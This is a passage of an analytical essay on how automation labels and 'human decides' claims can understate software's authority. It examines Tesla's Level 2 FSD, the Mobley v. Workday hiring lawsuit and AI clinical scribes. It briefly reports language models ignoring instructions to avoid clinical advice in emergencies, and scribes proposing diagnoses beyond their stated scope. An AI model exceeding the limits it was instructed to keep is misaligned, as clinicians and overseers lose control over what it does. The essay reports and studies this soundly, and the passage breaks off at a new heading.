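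When the DMV asked about the finished product, Tesla replied that it expected City Streets to "remain largely unchanged" in a full release, according to Electrek's *Tesla's communications with DMV over Full Self-Driving are released*. Tesla said it did not expect changes that would make the system responsible for the whole driving task, so the final release would also be Level 2. "True autonomous features", at Level 3 and above, would come later, after Tesla had validated them and obtained any permits it needed.

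Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, was much more optimistic in public. That December he said he was "extremely confident" that Tesla's cars would reach Level 5 by the end of 2021, Ars Technica reported. In January 2021 he told investors he was "highly confident" that the car would drive itself more reliably than a human, according to *Tesla informs regulator that level 5 autonomous driving unachievable by year end*.

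The DMV asked Moore about these claims at the March meeting. "Elon's tweet does not match engineering reality per CJ," the official wrote. Tesla's representatives said Musk was extrapolating from the rate of improvement, and they could not say whether that rate would bring the cars to Level 5 by year's end. The Los Angeles Times article *Tesla engineer told California DMV that Elon Musk overstated self-driving capability* called the memo a rare view of how Tesla's engineers reconciled Musk's expectations with regulators' concerns.

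According to the memo, higher levels would require roughly one or two million miles of driving per driver intervention. The entire pilot covered about 153,000 miles, too few to show that the software met this standard even if no driver had intervened. Tesla was also describing a performance threshold, whereas J3016 assigns levels according to a feature's design. Its engineers may have meant only that they would not design a car for an inattentive driver until the software was that reliable. Still, a manufacturer that plans to drop the supervising driver once its software is good enough seems to be developing a Level 4 feature.

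Fred Lambert, Electrek's editor, saw no contradiction between Tesla's letters and its earlier plans, because City Streets could stay at Level 2 while Tesla later released another feature, or a new version, that took over responsibility from the driver. This is consistent with J3016, which assigns a level to each feature rather than to the whole car. But that approach also lets the manufacturer influence the level by deciding where one feature ends and the next begins. Customers had bought a single package called Full Self-Driving, and Tesla had promised them that an update would eventually make their cars fully autonomous.

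The DMV also asked how Tesla checked whether an update had raised the level of automation. Tesla replied that the software was "still firmly in L2", that its team drove the cars every day before a release, and that it would notice Level 3 performance well in advance. In April the DMV wrote back that Tesla would seek permits if it developed features at Level 3 or above. Neither the released notes nor the letter sets an independent test or a date for another review, so the arrangement relied on Tesla to recognise and report the change.

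### What the updates changed

A later federal filing describes individual software updates, which the DMV correspondence does not list. The filing concerns Summon, which lets a user call a parked car over a short distance with a phone. Tesla classifies Summon as Level 2, with the user supervising through the app. NHTSA's published change log lists six over-the-air updates.

| Update | Available for cars in service | Added to new cars | Change |
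|---|---|---|---|
| SW-578998 | 15 January 2025 | 15 January 2025 | Turns off one detector of blocked cameras near closed garage doors, indoors and in tunnels, where other methods work better |
| SW-579185 | 15 January 2025 | 6 February 2025 | Same description |
| SW-578752 | 20 January 2025 | 9 March 2025 | Makes checks on the front camera stricter, to catch snow and condensation more often |
| SW-580322 | 30 January 2025 | 9 March 2025 | Same description |
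| SW-578839 | 6 February 2025 | 9 March 2025 | Adds a new neural network that maps occupied space, with the clearest gains at moving gates |
| SW-580514 | 11 September 2025 | 20 November 2025 | Makes the car respond to gates that a separate neural network has detected |

These six changes were sensible repairs, and five came within about a month of NHTSA opening an investigation into Summon crashes. The log gives the reason for each change but has no column for whether it affects what the user has to do. None of the changes altered the user's official role, so none gave Tesla a reason under J3016 to change the level.

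FSD could grow in the same way on public roads. J3016 puts no upper limit on how much driving a Level 2 system can do, as long as the driver has to supervise. An update can add junctions, U-turns or parking without changing the level. In 2020 Tesla listed construction zones among the things its beta couldn't handle. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) describes a drive through San Francisco in which FSD passed a construction zone, climbed Twin Peaks and parked. One successful drive is weak evidence of reliability, but the software clearly attempts far more now than the beta did, still at Level 2.

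The car's owner, an Uber driver named Rohullah Hashimi, estimated that he relied on the system about 95% of the time. That figure is one enthusiast's guess and may not be typical of Tesla owners.

Tesla has also changed how it checks that drivers are paying attention. Earlier versions required periodic pressure on the steering wheel, whereas FSD now uses a cabin camera to judge whether the driver is watching the road. The camera may be the better check, since a driver can hold the wheel without looking at the road. But drivers can now go much longer without touching the controls, and the "Level 2" label does not reflect this change.

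Better software can also make supervision worse. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* gives the example of a car that stops at only half of stop signs. Its driver will learn to be ready to brake at every one. If the car stops correctly at 999 signs in a row, the driver will probably not be ready at the thousandth. Each update that removes a common mistake gives the driver less reason to watch for rare ones, yet the Level 2 classification still assumes an attentive driver.

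### Regulators object to the name

Officials who have acted against Tesla over its descriptions of FSD have mostly objected that its marketing claimed too much. In May 2024, NHTSA emailed Tesla to complain that its social media posts conflicted with its instructions to drivers. According to the email, which NHTSA (2024) attached to a later letter, Tesla had reposted the story of a man who used FSD to travel 13 miles to an emergency room during a heart attack. Tesla had also reposted a video of a 50-minute drive home from a sporting event, adding only the price, "$99 / month". NHTSA thought such posts could encourage people to see FSD as a chauffeur or robotaxi, and asked Tesla to make its public messages match its manuals.

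California's case took longer. The DMV began investigating Tesla's advertising in 2021 and filed formal accusations in November 2023. One phrase at issue was Tesla's promise of trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) quotes the ruling's finding that Tesla's naming followed an "unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers".

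On 16 December, California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced that the agency had adopted the judge's findings but reduced the penalties. The DMV found both "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misleading because the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles when Tesla ran the advertisements, and still could not. Tesla had already switched to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", so the DMV gave it 60 days to deal with "Autopilot". On 17 February 2026, California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licences.

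In Europe, Tesla dropped the FSD name. On 6 October 2026, Germany's transport ministry called the name misleading because the system does not take over the full driving task. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, reports that Tesla had offered in September talks to rename the product "Tesla Assisted Driving". On its new German page, Tesla still promised that the car would drive its owner "almost anywhere" under supervision, and it kept the FSD name in the United States.

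In the German talks, the ministry agreed to support a version that could exceed the speed limit by up to 10%. The version approved in the Netherlands could reportedly exceed the limit it detected by up to 50%. Both are Level 2, so neither the name nor the level indicates that the Dutch version has considerably more operating authority.

### Whether drivers can supervise

NHTSA also treats FSD as driver assistance. Several of its investigations concern whether drivers can do what Level 2 requires of them. In late 2024 it opened an investigation into four crashes, one of them fatal, in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. It suspected that the drivers may not have known they were responsible for deciding whether conditions suited the system. In March 2026, after nine crashes, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Digital Trends'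 *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

A second investigation, opened in October 2025, covers FSD cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. Ott (2026), in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, reports that it applied to 2.9 million vehicles and that NHTSA had 62 complaints by December. Tesla says in its defence that it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene, but many drivers in these accidents said the car had given no warning. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, reports that NHTSA therefore planned to examine whether they had enough time to respond. The article also describes a Tesla video of a 93-year-old woman using FSD for road trips. A lawyer told Osmonbekov that the older people who would benefit most from such a car are often the least able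 to supervise it.

The Summon investigation has produced the clearest findings so far. NHTSA (2026) counted 159 incidents and 97 crashes, with no injuries. Most happened early in a session, when the car or the person with the phone failed to detect something nearby. The app did not always give users a complete view around the car, which made it harder for them to see an impact coming. NHTSA closed the case on 3 April 2026 because incidents were rare and minor, but noted that closing it did not rule out a safety defect. Some of these users had to supervise the car without the view they needed. Summon is still Level 2 under J3016 because its designers made the user the supervisor.

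Two recent crashes may add to this evidence. In June 2026 NHTSA began examining a crash in Texas in which a Tesla hit a house and killed a resident. The driver said he had been using driver assistance, according to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026). In October a Tesla drove through a motorway closure in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers. Digital Trends reports that the driver said he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators had not confirmed this, but the car's data logs may show whether it is true.

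### Was the label too low or the marketing too high?

Widen and Koopman argue in *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation, Does Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Release Comply with Law?* (2021) that the Level 2 label was too low. They wanted states to classify the beta as Level 3 or 4, and argued in JURIST that the feature Tesla said it intended to build was Level 4. If they are right, Tesla understated the beta's level from the start, and its customers were testing an unfinished driverless system without the training and public reports that California required of other companies.

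The Level 2 label may instead have been accurate and the marketing overstated. Tesla told the DMV in 2020 that the finished City Streets feature would need a supervising driver, and the FSD it sells to customers still needed one in late 2026. Smith, in *"Self-Driving" Means Self-Driving*, finds broad agreement in the industry, including at Tesla, that "self-driving" properly refers to a system whose user does not need to pay attention. By that standard, the name "Full Self-Driving" implied more autonomy than the Level 2 label did.

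For the cars that customers drive today, the second explanation is better supported. Tesla requires supervision, and regulators in California, Washington and Berlin all treat the product as driver assistance. The 2020–21 beta is harder to judge. Tesla's lawyers had a reason to understate the feature to an agency that could require permits, and Musk had a reason to overstate it to investors and buyers, so neither's statements are good evidence of what the engineers were designing. The DMV's 2025 decision does not settle the matter either, because an unfinished Level 4 feature would also be unable to drive a car safely on its own.

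Tesla's engineering requirements from those years would be much better evidence. If they specified that City Streets would always need a driver, Tesla's letters were accurate, but if they included conditions for removing the driver, the beta was probably a Level 4 test.

The history of Tesla's robotaxi software could also help test Widen and Koopman's case. NHTSA estimates that about 1,000 Tesla robotaxis use what it calls the Tesla Automated Driving System, according to UA.News' *NHTSA considers Tesla robotaxi school-zone speeding petition* (2026). SAE International reserves the term "automated driving system" for Levels 3 to 5. Widen and Koopman's case is stronger if Tesla made this system by improving City Streets until it no longer needed a driver, and weaker if Tesla developed a separate feature, as it told the DMV it would. The two could share some code in either case, so the design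 documents matter more than the code.

Figures on how far each version of FSD drives between necessary interventions would show how capable the software has become. But even a version that met Tesla's threshold of one or two million miles would remain at Level 2 if Tesla still designed it for a supervising driver. Data on how often drivers look away, and how often they correct the car in time, would show whether supervision works in practice.

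In its November 2024 letter, NHTSA told Tesla to supply some of this data, including monthly mileage with and without FSD, the software version in each crash, and the expected and actual reduction in crashes from each relevant update. But the requests about crashes and updates covered only poor visibility, so the answers could not show how well drivers supervise FSD in ordinary traffic.

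## Hiring software: who makes the decision

Tesla's Level 2 label depends on a driver who watches the road. Vendors of hiring software similarly say that their product only helps sort applications and that the employer decides whom to hire. But while a driver who stops watching may find out within seconds that the car needed help, a recruiter who never opens an application sees no sign that the software ranked a good candidate too low.

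### How the software scores, ranks and rejects

Workday sells a platform that employers use to collect and process job applications. Its Candidate Skills Match feature uses AI to extract the skills in a job posting and an applicant's résumé and assess how closely they match. The employer sees the result as "strong", "good", "fair", "low", "pending" or "unable to score". Workday gave this description in the discrimination lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday*, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes it in its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two more features in the case. Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants a recruiter might reconsider.

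A score has no effect until a person or a setting acts on it. An employer could display it beside each application, sort the list by it, hide everyone below a threshold, or have the system send rejections automatically. The model and its scores can be identical in all four cases, but the software's operating authority ranges from deciding nothing, when it only displays the score, to ending someone's application, when it sends the rejection. Sorting is harder to classify because an applicant placed 700th on a list has not been rejected, but the effect is the same if the recruiter stops reading at 50.

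Employers can also set their own rules, such as rejecting anyone without a nursing licence. The software then carries out a decision the employer has already made. This distinction became important in the lawsuit.

### A hypothetical vacancy with 1,000 applicants

Suppose a company receives 1,000 applications for one job. The software ranks them all. A recruiter opens the top 50 and invites ten people to interview. When the vacancy closes, the software sends everyone else a rejection. The company's approval form describes the software as "decision support; a recruiter decides who is interviewed".

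| Position in the ranking | Applicants | Opened by the recruiter | Invited to interview | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 50 | 50 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| 51 to 1,000 | 950 | 0 | 0 | 950 |

The form is correct in that the recruiter chose everyone who reached an interview. But the recruiter turned down only 40 people, while the software's ranking excluded the other 950 applicants, or 96% of those rejected. A more accurate entry would be "a recruiter chooses among the 50 applicants whom the software ranks highest".

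The recruiter in this example may not have time to read every application. At two minutes each, reading 50 takes an hour and 40 minutes, while reading all 1,000 would take more than 33 hours. Without the software, the recruiter might have read the first 50 to arrive and ignored the rest, which isn't a much better way to choose. But the order of arrival varies from one vacancy to the next, while a scoring tool may put the same person near the bottom every time, at every employer that uses it.

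### New York City's test, and who applies it

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use "automated employment decision tools" to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish it and notify candidates, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and has enforced the law since 5 July 2023.

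The statute covers software that produces a "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation, if the employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" (city code, hosted by American Legal Publishing). The ranking in the example seems to qualify easily, since it determines which applications the recruiter reads.

DCWP's rules define the phrase much more narrowly, listing three situations (JD Supra, *New York City Issues Regulations*). In the first, employers "rely solely on a simplified output", with "no other factors considered" (American Legal Publishing, *§ 5-300 Definitions*). In the original proposal, the alternatives were an output that serves as the dispositive criterion or one that modifies a conclusion (Ray and Paretti, 2022, *New York City Proposes Rules*). The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group,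 objected at the time that this interpretation was narrower than the statute, because the statute covers every automated process that substantially assists a decision (CDT, 2022).

Whether the rules cover the hypothetical company depends on which decision one looks at. For the 950 people whose applications nobody opened, the ranking was the only factor, so the first situation seems to apply. The company could reply, also accurately, that it was choosing ten people to interview and that its recruiter considered their experience, education and covering letters as well as their rank. The EU AI Act's exemption for software that performs only preparatory tasks raises a similar problem.

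The employer is the first to decide whether the law covers its software, and it has an obvious interest in reading the law narrowly. If it decides that the software isn't covered, it publishes no audit and gives no notice. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues examined 391 employers during the law's early period and found that few had posted an audit. They could not tell whether the others were breaking the law, because an employer with no audit might not use such software or might have decided that its software was out of scope. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) cites this "null compliance" as a reason the law has had limited effect.

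DCWP had the same difficulty. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The auditors examined 32 companies that DCWP had also reviewed. DCWP had found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The 17 are instances, not companies, and nobody had proved that any of them was a violation. Since both teams reviewed the same companies, the difference probably comes from how they checked.

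DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised DCWP's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. The Comptroller's summary, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, adds that DCWP had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits. DCWP committed to adopting most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and in 2026 the city council ordered a study of how such tools affect employees.

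Even a published audit would not show who decides, because it measures a tool's impact by race, ethnicity and sex, not how often recruiters depart from the tool's ranking. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* points out that city guidance also lets a vendor give the auditor data pooled from several employers. Two employers could therefore rely on the same audit even if one's recruiter reads every application and the other's stops at 50.

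### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and every employer rejected him. Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’* describes a rejection email that arrived at 1:30 on a weekend morning and made him suspect a machine. The hour suggests that software sent the email, but it does not show that software made the decision, because a recruiter could have made it hours earlier.

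Mobley's main legal theory is "disparate impact", under which a practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group more than others, even if nobody intended this. He sued the employers' software vendor rather than the employers, so he has to show that discrimination law applies to a company that would not have been his employer.

A Workday spokesperson responded in ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process" and that the company's tools "don't make hiring decisions". Workday also says its technology considers only job qualifications and that it tests its products for bias.

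Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint against Workday in January 2024. Mobley had argued that Workday was an employment agency, but Lin found he had not shown that it was sufficiently involved in procuring employees. He also had not specified whether the tools screened people by the employer's criteria, Workday's own algorithms or both, according to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.’s Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Lin allowed him to try again, arguing that Workday was the employers' agent.

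Federal discrimination law defines "employer" to include an employer's agents. Before ruling on the new complaint, Lin sent both sides written questions. In them, Lin noted that both sides agreed a company is an agent if it "exercised an administrative function traditionally exercised by the employer", and asked whether rejecting a candidate, rather than inviting them to interview, is such a function (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024).

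In July 2024 Lin ruled that the agent theory could proceed because Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated to Workday their "traditional function of rejecting candidates or advancing them to the interview stage", according to Law and the Workplace's *Job Applicant’s Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) notes that she dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination.

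Lin used a spreadsheet to illustrate the limit of her reasoning. If an employer sorts applicants by age in Excel and refuses to interview anyone above a cutoff, the maker of Excel is not the employer's agent, because the employer chose the criterion. According to Mobley, Workday's software does more than apply the employer's criteria, because it recommends some candidates and rejects others. By Lin's reasoning, Workday would not be the employer's agent when its software applies the nursing-licence rule, but it would be when its own model scores applicants.

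Agency law normally expects the employer to control its agent, which is a problem when the employer cannot see how the vendor's model works. In *Algorithm as Agent*, Chang (2026) argues that Lin's 2024 order gives courts a basis for overcoming this problem, and calls the solution "Functional Control Inversion". No appeal court has considered the argument in this case.

### Whether a "low" score is a recommendation

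Lin's order of May 2025 deals most directly with the claim that a person makes the decision. Mobley wanted to notify other applicants over 40 who had been "denied employment recommendations" by Workday, so they could join his age claim. Workday replied that nobody fitted this description, because it "does not recommend, screen out, or otherwise assess or predict" how applicants will do in a job.

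Lin compared this with Workday's other statements. Workday had advertised AI-driven "job recommendations" on its website, and the complaint quotes another passage about "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". (Recruiters use "disposition" to mean settling the outcome of an application.) Workday had also told the plaintiffs, in written answers to their questions, that Candidate Skills Match grades people from "strong" to "low". Like Tesla, Workday promised more automation in its marketing than it admitted to officials.

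Workday seemed to argue that its software does not make recommendations because it cannot reject anyone without some participation by the employer. Lin answered that participating in a decision is broader than rejecting someone automatically. Even if Workday was right about automatic rejection, an applicant with a "low" score could count as having been denied a recommendation.

Her definition has three parts. Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application. The result must have been something other than a recommendation to hire. Finally, either the employer must have received that result or the software must have rejected the applicant automatically. She left the two sides to work out which scores count, including whether anything below "strong" is a denial. Her definition is more useful for an approval form than the phrase "human decides" because a reviewer can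 check each part against the system's records.

The definition covers every applicant whose unfavourable score reached the employer, including those whose applications a recruiter then read carefully. Meeting the definition therefore shows that the software took part in a decision, but not that it determined the outcome. Lin did not need to resolve that question at that stage, because she was deciding who should receive notice of the lawsuit and took Mobley's plausible allegations as her starting point.

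### Where the case stands

Lin made three more rulings in 2026 that let most of the case proceed. In March she held that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age-discrimination law. Bussing, a lawyer who writes about employment, played down that order's reach in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, summing it up as "not much, carry on". In June Lin allowed claims under California law because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools there, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Bloomberg Law's *Workday Loses Bid to Toss AI Discrimination Suit in California* (2026) reports that she dismissed a racial-discrimination claim and the claims that treated Workday as a direct employer. In July she refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately.

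In September the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, they argue that Workday's tools apply common screening logic across employers and that a court can therefore decide for everyone at once whether the tools discriminate. More than 15,000 people had joined the separate age claim by October.

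Workday opposed the classes on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age group. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the filings, Workday mainly argues that two different companies built the three features, that each customer switches them on and configures them, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the great majority of the people who joined. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) adds that, according to Workday, most customers have never used the skills-matching feature.

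Workday also compares employers. The plaintiffs' declarations cover 112 employers that had enabled at least one of the features and nearly 500 that had not, and they report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from both groups. This weakens any inference from the number of rejections alone, because fewer than one in five of these employers had the AI turned on. But the comparison is poor evidence that the AI had no effect. Most applications for most jobs end in rejection or silence anyway, so the two groups would look alike even if the software had changed who got interviews. A better test would compare interview rates for similar applicants at the same employer before and after it enabled a feature.

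Lin has scheduled a hearing on both motions for 9 March 2027. As of mid-November 2026, she had not decided whether Workday's tools discriminate or whether Workday actually acted as its customers' agent. Her rulings so far establish only that a vendor cannot end such a case early by pointing out that a customer had the final say.

### Measuring who decides

A deployer can find out how much its recruiters decide without waiting for a court ruling. The usual measure is the override rate, the share of the software's recommendations that a person overturns. If this is near zero, either the software is very good or the person is approving whatever it suggests.

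A single override rate can be very misleading. In the hypothetical vacancy, the top 50 places count as recommendations to interview and the other 950 as recommendations to reject. The recruiter turned down 40 of the top 50, an override rate of 80%, which looks like strong human control. Over all 1,000 applicants the rate is 4%, and among the bottom 950, for whom the software's recommendation mattered most, it is zero. A company should therefore report separate rates for favourable and unfavourable recommendations, along with how many applications somebody opened.

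Even if the rate looks healthy, recruiters may not be forming their own opinions, since seeing the word "low" beside an application may change how they read it. A company could test this by hiding the scores on some applications until the recruiter has decided. If recruiters agree with the software much less often when they can't see its scores, the scores are influencing their judgement.

The time spent on each review helps to interpret the override rate. A recruiter who rejects 40 people in two minutes has not read 40 résumés, even if the form records a human review. Long times are weaker evidence that the recruiter read the résumé, because an application can stay open on the screen while the recruiter does something else.

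Neither figure covers applicants whose applications nobody reads. To check those, the company would have to draw some of the unopened applications at random and have a recruiter read them without seeing their rank. Suppose the recruiter reads 50 of the 950 and would have interviewed five. That suggests about 95 of the unread applicants deserved an interview, although a sample of 50 gives only a rough estimate. If the recruiter finds none, the ranking is probably working. The software would still be deciding those 950 cases, but the company would have some evidence for letting it do so.

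Much of the data needed for these checks already exists. Workday told the court that it can see which customers have enabled AI features, and that with a customer's consent it can retrieve the score that Candidate Skills Match gave an applicant. Workday's contracts generally bar it from looking at applicants' confidential data, so the employer is better placed to run the checks. The employer would have to combine the scores with its own records of who opened each application, when, and what happened next.

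These checks also need repeating, because the software's authority can grow without an update or a change of settings. If the next vacancy attracts 2,000 applicants and the recruiter still opens only 50 applications, the ranking determines the outcome for 1,950 applicants, up from 950, even though the entry on the approval form is still "a recruiter decides who is interviewed".

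## Clinical note-taking software that began to suggest diagnoses

An AI scribe is software that listens to a consultation, transcribes it and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor then corrects and approves. The doctor was present at the consultation, whereas the recruiter in the hiring example knew nothing about the applicants whose applications stayed unopened. Many scribes run on large language models, which can propose a diagnosis the doctor never mentioned as easily as they can draft a note.

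Canberra's public health service chose a scribe called MedTalk AI in November 2026. MacAndrew (2026) reports in *Canberra health service pilots Australian built AI scribe* that it drafts notes, referral letters and care plans, and that clinicians approve each note before it enters the medical record. The product "does not diagnose ...". That may well be accurate, and a hospital could copy it onto an approval form. The statement also matters legally, because software that does any of those things is probably a medical device and must meet much stricter requirements.

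### From a transcript to a test order

Suppose a patient complains of tiredness, thirst and frequent urination. The doctor suspects a urinary infection and asks for a urine sample. The table shows what scribes with increasingly advanced functions might do with this consultation. Its last column follows guidance from the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), which regulates medical devices in Australia, and *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), from its British counterpart, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA).

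| Function | What the scribe produces | Medical device? |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription | The conversation in writing | No |
| Summary | A short note of the symptoms, the suspected infection and the urine test | No |
| Coding | The standard code for a urinary infection, which the doctor named | No |
| Suggested diagnosis | "Consider diabetes", which nobody mentioned | Yes |
| Suggested test or treatment | A recommendation to measure blood glucose | Yes |
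| Automatic action | An order for the blood test, placed without the doctor's approval | Yes |

In clinical coding, the step from clerical work to diagnosis is small. An AI scribe that matches the words "urinary infection" to a code is doing clerical work. If it inferred the code for diabetes from the patient's thirst, it would be proposing a diagnosis, perhaps in the same box on the screen. A reviewer who reads "suggests clinical codes" on a feature list can't tell which the product does.

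Summaries raise a similar problem. Both regulators accept that a scribe can draft a discharge letter from the patient's record without becoming a medical device. The TGA adds that the product must not determine what is relevant in that record, but the MHRA's version of the example doesn't include this condition. A one-page letter about a patient with a long history has to leave something out. If the software chooses what to omit, the same feature could count as a medical device in Australia but not in the UK.

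A scribe's legal status is also a poor guide to what it can do without approval. A scribe that moves from summarizing to suggesting diagnoses becomes a device, even though the doctor still approves every word. The software gains authority only in the last row of the table. Neither regulator gives an example of a scribe whose only function is to file plain transcripts without review; in their one example of unreviewed filing, the software also orders tests. A hospital therefore needs to record separately what the scribe suggests and what it can do without approval.

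### How the vendor's wording affects the classification

Both countries classify these products by intended purpose. British regulators determine that purpose from the manufacturer's labelling, instructions and promotional materials. The manufacturer supplies much of the evidence, as Tesla does for the "design intent" behind its Level 2 label.

The MHRA gives the example of two scribes that work identically and only summarise consultations. Only the second is a medical device, because its manufacturer claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes". A vendor can therefore stay outside device law by describing the same software more modestly, and in this example the modest description is accurate.

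In another, harder example that both regulators use, a manufacturer describes its scribe as an administrative tool and adds a disclaimer that it makes no clinical suggestions. But users can request "insights", which include possible diagnoses and treatments, and the sales material discusses them. Both regulators call this product a device and reject the disclaimer. The TGA also considers how a reasonable user would use the product given its design and functions, so careful wording on a website should not be enough to avoid regulation.

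The MHRA makes more allowance for behaviour that the manufacturer did not plan. It says that the unrequested outputs language models sometimes produce "do not inherently introduce new intended purposes", although it expects manufacturers to design against them. A scribe that occasionally writes an invented diagnosis into its summary could therefore remain outside device law, while one that produced the same sentence through a button labelled "insights" would be covered, even though the doctor has to catch the sentence in both cases.

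The Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for doctors, warned that this approach could lead regulators to treat similar technologies differently based on their marketing rather than on how they work in practice.

Some Australian evidence supports that concern. *TGA weighs in on AI discussions*, published by the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners, quotes a TGA report in which developers claimed that their scribes were not devices because they only summarised notes. Users reported that scribes "frequently propose diagnosis or treatment options" beyond anything the clinician had said. The users' accounts don't give a rate, and some may describe stray output rather than a designed feature. If the accounts are accurate, though, the developers understated what their products did.

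### The American rule, and a test of general models

Under the federal law that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with ordinary medical information, and it must support a health professional rather than a patient. It must also let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. An AI scribe in the US could therefore suggest diabetes to a doctor and show its reasons without counting as a medical device. In Australia it would be a device, though perhaps an exempt one.

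In January 2026, the FDA loosened its guidance on software that offers a single recommendation rather than a list of options. It had previously treated such software as a device. It now does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the product meets the other conditions. This is reasonable, since a doctor gains nothing from a list padded with bad options. But it makes the doctor's review of the software's reasoning more important, and doctors may not have time for that review in an emergency.

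In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Weissman and colleagues tested whether general-purpose language models would limit themselves to decision support that the FDA does not regulate as a medical device. They gave GPT-4 and Llama 3 instructions based on the FDA's criteria, then presented clinical scenarios that included preventive care and emergencies. The models generally followed the instructions on preventive care but readily gave device-like advice in emergencies. Both models are now old, and neither was a commercial scribe with its own filters, so the study cannot show how often today's products do this. It does show that instructing a model to avoid clinical advice is a weak safeguard, so a hospital should ask for test results from the finished product.

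### Australia moves towards enforcement

In July 2025 the TGA published *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of Medical Device Software including Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the results of a wider review of its rules. Later that year it began examining scribes because some were introducing features "such as diagnostic and treatment suggestions", according to Information Age's *TGA stepping up regulation of AI scribes in healthcare*.

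The TGA identified about 100 suppliers in Australia and sent them a voluntary survey, which 40 answered. It then examined the 12 most widely used products. Eight had functions that probably made them medical devices, two were unlikely to be devices, and the TGA needed more information about the other two, according to Information Age's *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle* (2026).

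The TGA chose the most popular scribes, which may also have the most features, so its finding that eight out of 12 were unregistered devices doesn't mean that two-thirds of all scribes are. Popular products are the ones most patients will encounter, though. The finding also doesn't mean that the eight were unsafe, since the question was what kind of product they were.

The TGA noted that vendors had designed and marketed many of these products for transcription and administration, and that some suppliers may never have considered device rules. Some hospitals may therefore have approved a transcription tool that later began to give advice. The published counts don't show whether this happened at any particular hospital, because they don't include when vendors added each function or whether customers had to turn it on.

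TGA guidance deals directly with features that arrive after purchase. If an update gives a scribe a therapeutic use, the product becomes a device, and the developer has three choices:

- stop supplying the product until it is on the Australian Register of Therapeutic Goods
- remove the new function
- establish that the product qualifies for an exemption for clinical decision support.

To qualify for the exemption, the scribe may only make recommendations to a health professional and must not replace their judgement. It must show how it generated each recommendation and must not analyse information from another medical device. The developer must notify the TGA and still meet safety and performance requirements. Some of the eight products may qualify, and so may not need to be on the register. The TGA also intends to check claims of exemption. *Software and AI compliance and reforms* (Harradine,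 2026), a presentation by a TGA official, lists a systematic review of products that developers have notified as exempt.

Harradine also sets out the TGA's enforcement options, from education and warning letters to civil penalties and criminal prosecution. In early August, Tracey Duffy, who heads the TGA's product quality division, told a conference that the scribe review had "moved into compliance action" after 12 months of discussions with companies. According to The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026), she said the TGA had found "scope creep", AI that influenced clinicians' decisions, and a lack of monitoring. She announced no individual case and said only that action could follow over the next 12 months.

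Enforcement could also change what a hospital's scribe does. The form that suppliers filled in for the TGA's review, *Digital Scribes*, warned them that they might have to withdraw their product or remove features. Doctors who rely on a list of suggested tests might then lose it unexpectedly, so hospitals need to know when functions are removed as well as when they are added.

### England changes the classification

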